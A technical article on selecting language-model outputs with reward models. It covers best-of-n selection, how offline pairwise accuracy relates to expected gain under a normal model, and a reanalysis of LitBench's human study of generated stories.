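# Selecting Better Outputs with Reward Models, and Whether Offline Accuracy Predicts Human Judgement

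## What does it mean to select an output with a reward model?

A language model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution, so running the same prompt twice usually gives two different answers, one of which is usually better. Best-of-n selection takes advantage of this variation by sampling n answers to one prompt, scoring them with a second model, and keeping only the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the answers is the generator, the n answers are the candidate pool, and any system that scores or ranks them is a verifier. For stories, summaries or advice, where no test can settle which answer is right, the verifier is usually a reward model. Developers train it on people's comparisons or ratings so that its scores predict which output people will prefer.

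Selecting outputs by a learned score predates ChatGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The verifier was not a reward model, because it learned from whether final answers were correct rather than from people's preferences.

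A recent example comes from coding agents. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer, called a critic, on about 150,000 segments of real users' work with the coding agent OpenHands. They used it to choose among eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. On tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, OpenHands (2026) reports that the critic chose a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random selection. A perfect selector would reach 100% on these tasks because each has at least one successful attempt, so the critic closed a bit over a third of the gap between random and perfect selection. The critic does less in the OpenHands product, where it scores finished work and can trigger another attempt after a low score. The documentation still labels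 this feature experimental.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and n is 4. The generator runs four times independently and produces four stories. The reward model takes the prompt and one story at a time and outputs a score for each story, say 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8. The second story has the highest score, so the user sees only that one.

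In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the procedure draws y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator's distribution for prompt x, computes the score r(x, yᵢ) of each, and returns the yᵢ with the largest score. n varies widely. Wang and colleagues chose among 8 attempts, while Cobbe and colleagues chose among 100 solutions. Each extra candidate requires another full generation and raises the expected top score, but whether the story also gets better depends on the verifier.

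Some tasks allow selection without a learned scorer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes selecting an answer by majority vote, by having a second language model check the work, or by using a learned scoring model. With 256 samples per question and the learned scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and accuracy kept rising with more samples after majority voting had stopped improving. But majority voting only works when different samples can give the same answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it can't choose among several stories written for the same prompt.

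### How a reward model learns its scores

Each training example is a prompt with a pair of answers and a person's judgement of which is better. The preferred answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the resulting model on these pairs.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, links the scores to human choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

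loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen story scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be only 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3 in the right direction gives 0.05. Training raises the chosen story's score relative to the rejected one's in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the reversed one. It therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs the model ranks the wrong way round, and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

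Because the formula contains only a difference, a constant added to both scores cancels out. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only score differences. A score of 1.1 therefore means nothing by itself. Since both answers in a pair share a prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts, so a story that scores 1.1 may be no better than a summary that scores 0.2. This does not affect best-of-n, which compares scores only among candidates for the same prompt.

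### Generative reward models and LLM judges

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, takes little compute to run but doesn't explain why one answer is better than another. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text. For *LitBench*, a benchmark for judging creative writing, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' upvotes as the labels. The scalar model scored each story separately, while the generative model read two stories marked A and B and output the letter of the one it judged better. Another version of the generative model, trained on rationales that GPT-4.1 had produced, wrote out its reasoning before giving the letter.

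A scalar model needs n passes to score n candidates, and the scores give a full ranking. A model that compares two answers at a time needs a knockout tournament of n − 1 comparisons just to find a winner, and its choice can depend on which answer comes first. *GRAM*, a 2025 paper on generative reward models, avoids the tournament by having the model write a reference answer and scoring each candidate by comparison with it.

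An LLM judge is a general language model that works from a prompt, without training for the task. Fein and colleagues gave their judges two stories and instructions to explain before deciding, and ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first or second position. The terms are used loosely, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model. It is more useful to distinguish them by training, because a reward model is trained on thousands of examples of the taste it should predict, while an LLM judge has only its general knowledge and a paragraph of instructions. On LitBench's test pairs, the best trained models matched the readers' preference 78% of the time, and the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it 73% of the time.

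### Offline accuracy

Both of those percentages are offline accuracies, meaning the share of held-out, labelled comparisons in which the verifier gives the higher score to the output people preferred. Measuring this takes little effort because nobody has to generate or judge new outputs. Fein and colleagues count a pair as correct whenever r_chosen > r_rejected, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 3.

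Random scores would get 50% of pairs right, so 78% should be compared with 50% rather than with zero. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one correct answer and three incorrect ones per prompt, and a verifier succeeds only if it gives the correct answer the highest score. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time, because each of the four answers is equally likely to come top. Malik and colleagues chose this lower baseline to leave more room between guessing and the strongest models. On the same answers, a verifier cannot rank the correct one above all three rivals more often than it ranks it above a single rival, so 75% on a four-way test is a better result than 75% on pairs.

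### Why the labels are noisy

Even a flawless verifier would score below 100%, because the people who supply the labels disagree. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers with unusual care, but the labellers still agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Some of this disagreement is error, for which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes such as fatigue, interface design and standards that drift over time. Labellers also differ in taste, so one may want the detailed answer that another finds too long, without either being mistaken. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences stay ill-defined or far from universal even under structured annotation rules.

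If every pair has a right answer and each rater finds it independently with probability q, two raters will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% then implies that q is about 0.84. A verifier that always picked the right answer would match a single rater's labels only 84% of the time, and one that was right on 90% of pairs would have a measured accuracy of about 77%. *TripScore* (2025) applies a similar correction to ratings of travel plans with three possible verdicts, which raises the agreement between model and raters from 60% to about 69%.

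That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that there is a right answer. When raters differ in taste, there is no right answer to recover, and a single score can at best match the majority's preference.

If 60 out of 100 people prefer story a to story b, the Bradley-Terry loss over their choices is lowest when a scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above b. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the stories nearly equal or 60 loved a and 40 loved b. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each rater, so that a careless rater's choices are treated as nearly random. This helps much less when careful raters want different things, so some researchers fit separate scores for different raters or groups.

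### Selection leaves the generator alone

Reward models are better known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the developer uses the scores to train the generator. The generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty for the distance between the generator's distribution over answers and the one it started from. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the generator from drifting into exploiting flaws in the reward model.

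Best-of-n doesn't change the generator's weights, and it can return only what the generator already writes within n tries. It also uses compute differently from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model, after which each summary took one generation. Best-of-n avoids this reinforcement learning but needs n generations for every prompt.

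Selection also tests a verifier more cleanly than reinforcement learning does. The verifier chooses one output from a pool of candidates, and people compare it with a random candidate from the same pool. Both outputs come from the same generator and prompt, so a consistent preference for the selected one is due to the verifier. After reinforcement learning, the result also depends on the training algorithm, the size of the penalty and how long training ran.

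### Where offline accuracy and human judgement can part

A developer choosing a verifier usually knows little about it beyond its offline accuracy, but needs to know how people will judge what it selects from the generator's future outputs. The central question is whether offline accuracy predicts those judgements. It can fail to do so at three points.

The outputs in a candidate pool differ from those in the benchmark. LitBench's test pairs are stories by Reddit users, whereas a candidate pool holds stories by a language model, whose writing has different patterns and faults. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in coding. Critics that they trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.48 on real users' outcomes, slightly below chance. AUC is the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. The definition of success also changed,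 from passing tests to code that survived into the final version, so unfamiliar outputs may explain only part of the poor result.

The candidates may also be closer in quality than benchmark pairs. Benchmark builders favour clear cases because the labels on them are more trustworthy. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs of stories whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. In one part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers by altering the prompt so that the text came out off-topic. A candidate pool consists of several attempts by one generator at one prompt, with the near ties left in. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a true quality gap of 2 means that 88% of people agree on the better answer, and a gap of 0.2 means 55%. A verifier that is reliable on wide gaps can be close to useless on narrow ones.

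Finally, best-of-n selects the highest score in the pool, so it is more exposed to badly inflated scores than offline accuracy, which is an average over ordinary pairs. Suppose one in a hundred of the generator's answers has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. Only about 2% of random pairs would contain such an answer, so offline accuracy would barely change. But a pool of 8 would contain one about 8% of the time and a pool of 100 about 63% of the time, and best-of-n would then select a flawed answer. Cobbe and colleagues saw something like this in mathematics, where results improved up to 400 candidates and then declined, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as a common pattern in best-of-n. Flaws this rare seldom appear among four or eight candidates, so if selection from a small pool disappoints, unfamiliar outputs or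 near ties are more likely causes.

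## How much better should the selected output be at a given accuracy?

Best-of-2 keeps whichever of two outputs the verifier scores higher, so it keeps the better one as often as the verifier ranks such pairs correctly. For example, a verifier with 78% accuracy on pairs of outputs from a given generator will keep the better output 78% of the time.

Estimating the gain for larger pools requires an assumption about how scores relate to quality, because pairwise accuracy alone doesn't show how large the verifier's mistakes are or where in the range they fall. The usual assumption is that score and quality are jointly normal among the outputs for one prompt. Each then follows a bell curve, and their correlation ρ measures how closely they move together. The scores carry no information about quality when ρ = 0 and rank the pool perfectly when ρ = 1. Under this assumption, accuracy determines ρ,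 and ρ determines the expected gain for every pool size n.

### From accuracy to correlation

Take two random candidates and subtract one from the other, in score and in quality. The verifier ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Under joint normality, the probability of this is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula can be derived by representing each pair of outputs as a point on a page, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Two lines through the centre meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The quality difference is positive on one side of the first line, and the score difference is positive on one side of the second. The verifier errs only when the two differences have opposite signs, so it errs in two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. For ρ = 0.77 the angle is about 40 degrees, so the wedges cover about 80 of the 360 degrees,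 or 22%, and accuracy is 78%.

Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces an equivalent formula to Stieltjes in 1889. *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) illustrates the result with Karl Pearson's data on height, where fathers and sons had a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

Solving for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). Accuracies of 60%, 70%, 78% and 90% correspond to ρ of about 0.31, 0.59, 0.77 and 0.95. The same gain in accuracy therefore raises ρ more when accuracy is closer to chance. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.28 to ρ, compared with only 0.14 from 80% to 90%.

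### From correlation to expected gain

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the second step in a few lines. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from the pool's average. Quality then equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the remainder averages zero in the selected output, and the selected output's expected quality is ρ times its expected score. That score is the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

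expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normals)

The expected maximum has no simple formula, but the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Multiplying by ρ gives the expected gain over a random candidate, in standard deviations of quality within the pool:

| Offline accuracy | ρ | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
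|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 78% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Choosing from 16 candidates with a 70% accurate verifier improves the output as much as choosing from 4 with a perfect one. A 78% accurate verifier needs 56 candidates to match a perfect one with 16. Reddy and Karmakar also derive a simpler formula for the number of candidates needed, n^(1/ρ²), which would give 107 instead of 56. They warn that it holds only for very large pools and badly overstates the number needed at practical sizes.

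A verifier's recovery is the share of the perfect selector's gain that it achieves. The OpenHands critic's recovery was 0.38. Under joint normality, recovery equals ρ whatever the pool size, so dividing any row by the bottom row gives ρ. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (Jiang, Lu and Gao, 2026) derives the same law and checks it on models that generate video. The correlation between scores and measured quality explained about 63% of the variation in recovery, which is decent support for a model with one parameter but leaves a lot unexplained.

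### What people would see in a comparison

Human studies usually report how often people prefer the selected output, so the gains here are converted into win rates against a fresh random output from the same generator. A perfect selector choosing from n = 4 outputs wins 80% of the time, because the fresh output is the best of all five one time in five. At 78% accuracy, the normal model gives win rates of about 73%, 86% and 93% for n = 4, 16 and 64. At 60% accuracy, they are about 59%, 65% and 70%.

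In small pools, the win rate depends heavily on what the selected output is compared with. At n = 2, the output chosen by the verifier with 78% accuracy wins 78% of comparisons against the discarded output but only about 63% against a fresh one. The discarded output is easier to beat because it is usually the worse of the pair.

These win rates refer to true quality, but real raters make mistakes. If each rater identifies the better output 84% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates implied, a true win rate of 73% would be observed as 66%. The same mistakes also lower measured offline accuracy. A verifier measured at 78% would then be right on about 91% of pairs, which raises the true win rate at n = 4 to 79% and the observed one to 70%. A developer who ignores rater error in both the offline test and the human comparison would predict 73%, only three points too high, because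 the two omissions largely cancel. This calculation assumes that raters are equally noisy in both settings and err at the same rate on every pair, whereas they err more on near ties.

### When the candidates are alike

The correlation depends on the pool as well as the verifier. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an error that is independent of it. Let s be the standard deviation of quality within the pool and e the standard deviation of the error. Then

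ρ = s / √(s² + e²)

At 78% accuracy, the verifier's error e is about 0.83 times the spread s. If the same verifier scores a pool with a quarter of that spread, such as four stories that share a plot and differ in a few sentences, its error stays the same, but ρ falls from 0.77 to 0.29 and accuracy falls from 78% to 59%.

The gain falls much further than the accuracy, because the verifier now recovers a smaller share of a smaller possible improvement. With four candidates and the original spread, the gain was 0.79 standard deviations. Measured in the same units, halving the spread cuts the gain to 0.27, and quartering it cuts the gain to 0.07. Once the verifier's error is much larger than the spread, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the spread. A developer could widen the spread by sampling more varied outputs, but this helps only if average quality doesn't drop by more than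 selection adds.

Excluding close pairs from a benchmark, by contrast, raises measured accuracy. Under the normal model, a verifier that ranks 70% of random pairs correctly is right on about 81% of the half with the widest quality gaps and 59% of the other half. If a benchmark kept only the wide half, measured accuracy would be 81%, and the conversion formula would predict a recovery above 0.8 instead of 0.59. LitBench drops pairs of stories with similar upvotes, which probably inflates its accuracies in this way, but upvotes track quality too loosely to estimate by how much.

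The table therefore applies only to accuracy on random pairs from the generator's own pools.

### Right-or-wrong answers

A mathematics answer or a program is often simply right or wrong, and a bell curve describes such quality badly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, after which the system submits a random accepted one. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and b the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. Then

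probability of submitting a correct answer = (a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n answers, which approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 correct answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones. As the generator draws more samples, the success rate therefore levels off at 27/34, or 79%. It reaches 64% with n = 4 samples, 77% with n = 8 and 79% with n = 16. A perfect verifier would reach 99.7% with n = 16. For n = 1, the formula gives 27%, below the generator's own 30%, because Iyengar counts rejecting every answer as a failure.

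False positives matter more than false negatives. Halving the false positives in this example raises the ceiling from 79% to 89%, while eliminating the false negatives raises it only to 81%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives cap accuracy whatever the compute budget. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that when there are no false positives, false negatives only delay convergence to 100%, since sampling will eventually produce a correct answer that the verifier accepts.

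Offline accuracy doesn't reflect this asymmetry or the difficulty of the task. Given one right and one wrong answer, the example verifier picks the right one 90% of the time, with a coin flip deciding when it accepts or rejects both. If the generator is right on only 5% of samples, that accuracy is still 90%, but the ceiling drops from 79% to 32% because most accepted answers are now wrong.

A set of questions usually mixes easy ones with ones the generator almost never solves, so applying the formula to the average success rate gives too optimistic a result. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%. A verifier can only select a correct answer if the generator produced one, so no verifier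 could exceed 61% with ten tries.

### Why accuracy counts for more in selection than in training

A perfectly accurate reward model ranks the best candidate first in every pool, so no other model can beat it at best-of-n. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and show that the guarantee does not hold for reinforcement learning.

The methods differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses how far apart they are. Compressing the scores into a narrow band without changing their order would leave the output selected by best-of-n the same. But if the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the generator is likely to write, reinforcement learning is slow, even when the model ranks those outputs correctly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the variance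 of the scores across the generator's outputs for a prompt. They prove a lower bound on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger.

They tested this by compressing the scores of the ground-truth reward while preserving their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. When they used it to train a generator with 2.8 billion parameters, ground-truth reward rose more slowly than with less accurate reward models, which misranked at least a third of pairs of the generator's outputs. With longer training, though, ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could decline.

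Several studies have found that more accurate reward models don't reliably produce better generators after reinforcement learning. Low reward variance can explain this result, but it doesn't affect best-of-n selection unless scores are so close that rounding creates ties. The training result therefore doesn't show that accuracy is a poor guide to selection.

Both methods depend on which outputs were used to measure accuracy. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on stored pairs and another only on pairs from the generator. The first scored 76.2% on stored pairs and 58.7% on the generator's outputs, while the second scored 63.0% on stored pairs and 66.0% on the generator's outputs. The stored-pair accuracies, converted to ρ, predict recoveries of 0.73 for the first model and 0.40 for the second, so a developer would choose the first. On the generator's outputs, the predictions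 are 0.27 and 0.48, and the second is clearly better. The labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, so the experiment shows how far accuracy can shift between sets of outputs, but not what people would have preferred.

### Where the normal model breaks down

The normal model's least trustworthy assumption is that score and quality are related in the same way at the top of the score range, where best-of-n selections fall, as in the middle.

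Reddy and Karmakar found that predictions based on correlation can be too high or too low. In a task of writing small programs, a learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect selector's result at n = 4,096. LLM judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 at n = 32. Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be low even for a judge that ranks the best answers well. When Reddy and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks instead, their predictions for the judges had a median error of 4%. Pairwise accuracy also depends only on ranks, so a ρ derived from it avoids that problem. It doesn't correct the prediction for the learned verifier, whose flaws led it to overrate some outputs in a large pool.

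Skewed scores are therefore fairly harmless. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that reward scores are often skewed overall but close to normal in the upper tail. This helps predict how high the top score will be, but not whether the output with that score is good.

Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that wrong answers can outnumber correct ones among the highest scores, despite a lower average, if their scores are more spread out. This can happen even when every distribution is normal. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with normally distributed scores that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A random correct answer outscores a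 random wrong one 67% of the time, but among answers scoring above 3, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by almost three to one.

How bad this gets depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and its extremes are rare enough, selecting harder can keep raising true quality without limit. The paper focuses on heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds, however, that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures that heavy-tailed rewards can cause in reinforcement learning.

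Scores can also tie, which the normal model rules out because it treats them as continuous. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a recovery of 21% where the normal model predicted 27%, and the judge gave many tied scores.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the win rate without assuming normality. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as the generator does, so it can multiply the verifier's pairwise error by at most n. Judged by the verifier's own scores, the selected output beats a new one from the generator with probability n/(n + 1), and the true win rate can fall short of this by at most n times the pairwise error. With 99% accuracy and n = 4, the win rate is at least 80 − 4 = 76%. With 78% accuracy, the possible shortfall is 88 points, so the bound guarantees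 nothing. The normal model predicted a win rate of 73% in that case, but at the accuracies reward models reach on stories, that prediction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the errors.

The assumption is safer for small pools. In the example with widely spread wrong answers, an answer scoring above 3 appears in 17% of 4-answer pools but 95% of 64-answer pools, so the table's n = 4 column is much more reliable than its n = 64 column.

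## Did accuracy on human-written stories carry over to newly generated ones?

In LitBench, Fein and colleagues tested one reward model on both human-written and newly generated stories. On existing pairs of Reddit stories, it agreed with readers' votes 78% of the time. They then used it to rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked people to compare the highest-scored story with the lowest-scored one. People chose the highest-scored story about 57% of the time. If the 78% accuracy had carried over, they should have chosen it almost every time.

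### From Reddit votes to labels

The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where users post premises, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues trained on stories from before 2023 and tested on stories from 2023 onwards, so the two sets don't overlap.

Raw vote counts are a poor label, partly because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, along with the close pairs mentioned earlier. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a model could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. They then removed pairs until the longer story won only half the time.

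This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The test pairs draw on 3,543 stories averaging 550 words. The public copy of the test set, SAA-Lab's *LitBench-Test*, lists 2,381 pairs and contains only Reddit comment IDs, so users have to fetch the stories from Reddit.

Fein and colleagues tested the filters by training small reward models on less carefully filtered data. One learned from 395,000 pairs without the posting-time rule, and its accuracy on the LitBench test pairs levelled off at 65%. Another learned from 1.03 million pairs without the length correction. Its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it usually preferred the longer story. Both did worse than a model of the same size trained on LitBench's own pairs, although they had 9 and 23 times as much data.

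The filters clearly help a model predict this test set. But the test pairs went through the same filters, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining votes measure writing quality.

### Accuracy on the stored pairs

| Verifier | Offline accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, answers with a letter | 78% |
| Generative reward model, reasons first | 72% |
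| LLM judge: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| LLM judge: DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| LLM judge: GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| LLM judge: Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about two points, so the trained models' five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be luck. Training on votes made a large difference. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58% as a judge, and a trained one of the same size scored 78%.

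Writing out reasons before the verdict lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning mostly adds noise in matters of taste. The model had learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, which was only 70% accurate as a judge, so poor training examples may partly explain the drop.

General-purpose reward models do much worse on these pairs. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public ones, which scored between 57% and 70%. One of them, RM-R1-14B, scored 65% on LitBench, compared with 81% on the general benchmark RM-Bench. Much of the 78% therefore seems to come from learning this forum's preferences.

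### The test on new stories

For the human study, Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. (Their wording could also mean 64 from each generator, which would barely change the calculations below.) The scalar Llama model scored all the stories, and people then compared the highest-scored and lowest-scored stories for each prompt.

Fein and colleagues recruited 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain through the platform Prolific and paid them at least $12 an hour to judge the pairs. Each pair received 10 to 13 votes, for a total of 400 to 520, or roughly ten per worker.

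The comparison here is with the lowest-scored of 64 candidates. That candidate should be easier to beat than a random draft, which is what best-of-n selection would replace in a product.

In their July 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues report that workers chose the story the reward model scored higher 57% of the time and the other story 41%, without explaining the missing 2%. In the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026, the figures are 56.4% and 43.6%. Without the missing 2%, the preprint's 57% would be 58%, so the published result is slightly weaker.

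### What 78% accuracy should have produced

Under the normal model from the previous section, 78% accuracy corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.77 between score and quality. The highest and lowest of 64 scores are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected difference in quality is ρ times that, or 3.6 standard deviations. Variation in quality that the score doesn't capture gives this difference a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ²)), or 0.9. The expected difference is about four times as large, so the highest-scoring story should lose to the lowest-scoring one in fewer than one comparison in a thousand.

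The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies. It assumes that people always recognise the better story.

| Accuracy on random pairs from the pool | ρ | Highest-scored of 64 beats lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 52% | 0.06 | 58% |
| 55% | 0.16 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 86% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 99% |
| 78% | 0.77 | over 99.9% |

Comparing extremes magnifies small amounts of skill, so even a verifier with 60% accuracy should have won 86% of the time. The preprint's result implies a ρ of about 0.06, and the published result implies about 0.05. At either value, the reward model would correctly rank only about 52% of random pairs from the pool.

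Correcting for ordinary rater error hardly changes this. Suppose each worker recognises the better story 84% of the time, the rate implied earlier by agreement among raters of Reddit summaries. The observed win rate of 56.4% would correspond to a true win rate of 59% and a ρ of 0.07.

The preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge on the stored pairs, performed at chance in the human study. The published paper gives no result for an LLM judge in that study, and neither version describes how Claude took part. If Claude judged the same 40 pairs, the comparison favoured the reward model, because the pairs came from the extremes of the reward model's own ranking. For Claude they were ordinary pairs, and on ordinary pairs the reward model itself would be right about 52% of the time, which a sample of 40 can't distinguish from chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that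 the reward model is better than Claude at judging new stories.

### Were the stories too alike to tell apart?

A low vote share doesn't prove that the reward model chose badly, because the 64 stories may have been so similar that the workers were close to guessing.

This explanation would be enough on its own only if workers' comparisons were extremely noisy. If ρ had stayed at 0.77, the random error in a worker's comparison would have to be about 20 times the standard deviation of quality among the stories. A worker comparing two random stories from the pool would then pick the better one only 52% of the time.

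A mixture of the two explanations is more plausible. Suppose the reward model's errors are as large on the new stories as on Reddit stories, and workers could spot the better of two random Reddit stories 84% of the time. The published result would follow if the spread of quality within a pool were about 15% of the spread among Reddit stories on one prompt. In that case, ρ would fall to about 0.18 and accuracy on random pairs to 56%, even though the reward model's errors were no larger. Stories that one or two generators write for a single premise could well be that similar in quality, but nobody has measured this.

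People agree when stories differ clearly. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), trained annotators compared human-written stories with machine-written ones and judged the human story more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. Two stories by the same generator differ much less, so this result shows only that judgements of stories are not always close to random.

The individual votes on each of the 40 pairs would help most in telling the explanations apart. If the stories were nearly indistinguishable, every pair should have split close to 56–44, though with about 12 voters per pair, the shares would vary by some 15 points through chance alone. If workers saw clear differences that the reward model missed, the votes should be lopsided, such as 11 to 1 for the model's favourite on some prompts and 11 to 1 against it on others.

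Near-even splits could also arise if workers had clear but different preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on anonymous model outputs. Rankings fitted to one person's votes had an average correlation of just 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different way of computing the individual rankings raised it to 0.43, so much of the disagreement may come from fitting a ranking to few votes. Showing the same workers the same pairs again some weeks later would help distinguish firm tastes from guessing, because only workers with firm tastes would consistently repeat their choices.

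Having the same workers judge some of LitBench's Reddit pairs would also help. If they matched the votes on those pairs but split evenly on the machine-written ones, the problem would be the new stories or the model's handling of them. If they didn't match the votes on the Reddit pairs either, the labels would be the more likely cause.

A developer who uses this reward model on similar stories can expect about the same benefit whichever explanation is right. A random draft sits about halfway between the two extremes, so readers would prefer the best of 64 to a random draft only 53% or 54% of the time. But the remedy depends on the explanation. More varied candidates would help if the stories were too alike, while a model that misjudges machine writing needs training on machine-written stories that people have compared.

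### How certain is the 56%?

The roughly 460 votes behind the published 56.4% are not independent, because a dozen people judged each pair of stories. Treating them as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 61%, which excludes an even split. But a study with 40 other prompts would have given a different result partly because the stories would have been different, and collecting more votes per pair would not reduce that uncertainty.

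In the extreme case, where all voters on each pair agree, the 40 prompts give only 40 independent results. The reward model's favourite would have won about 23 of them, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time. The interval for its win rate would run from about 41% to 72%.

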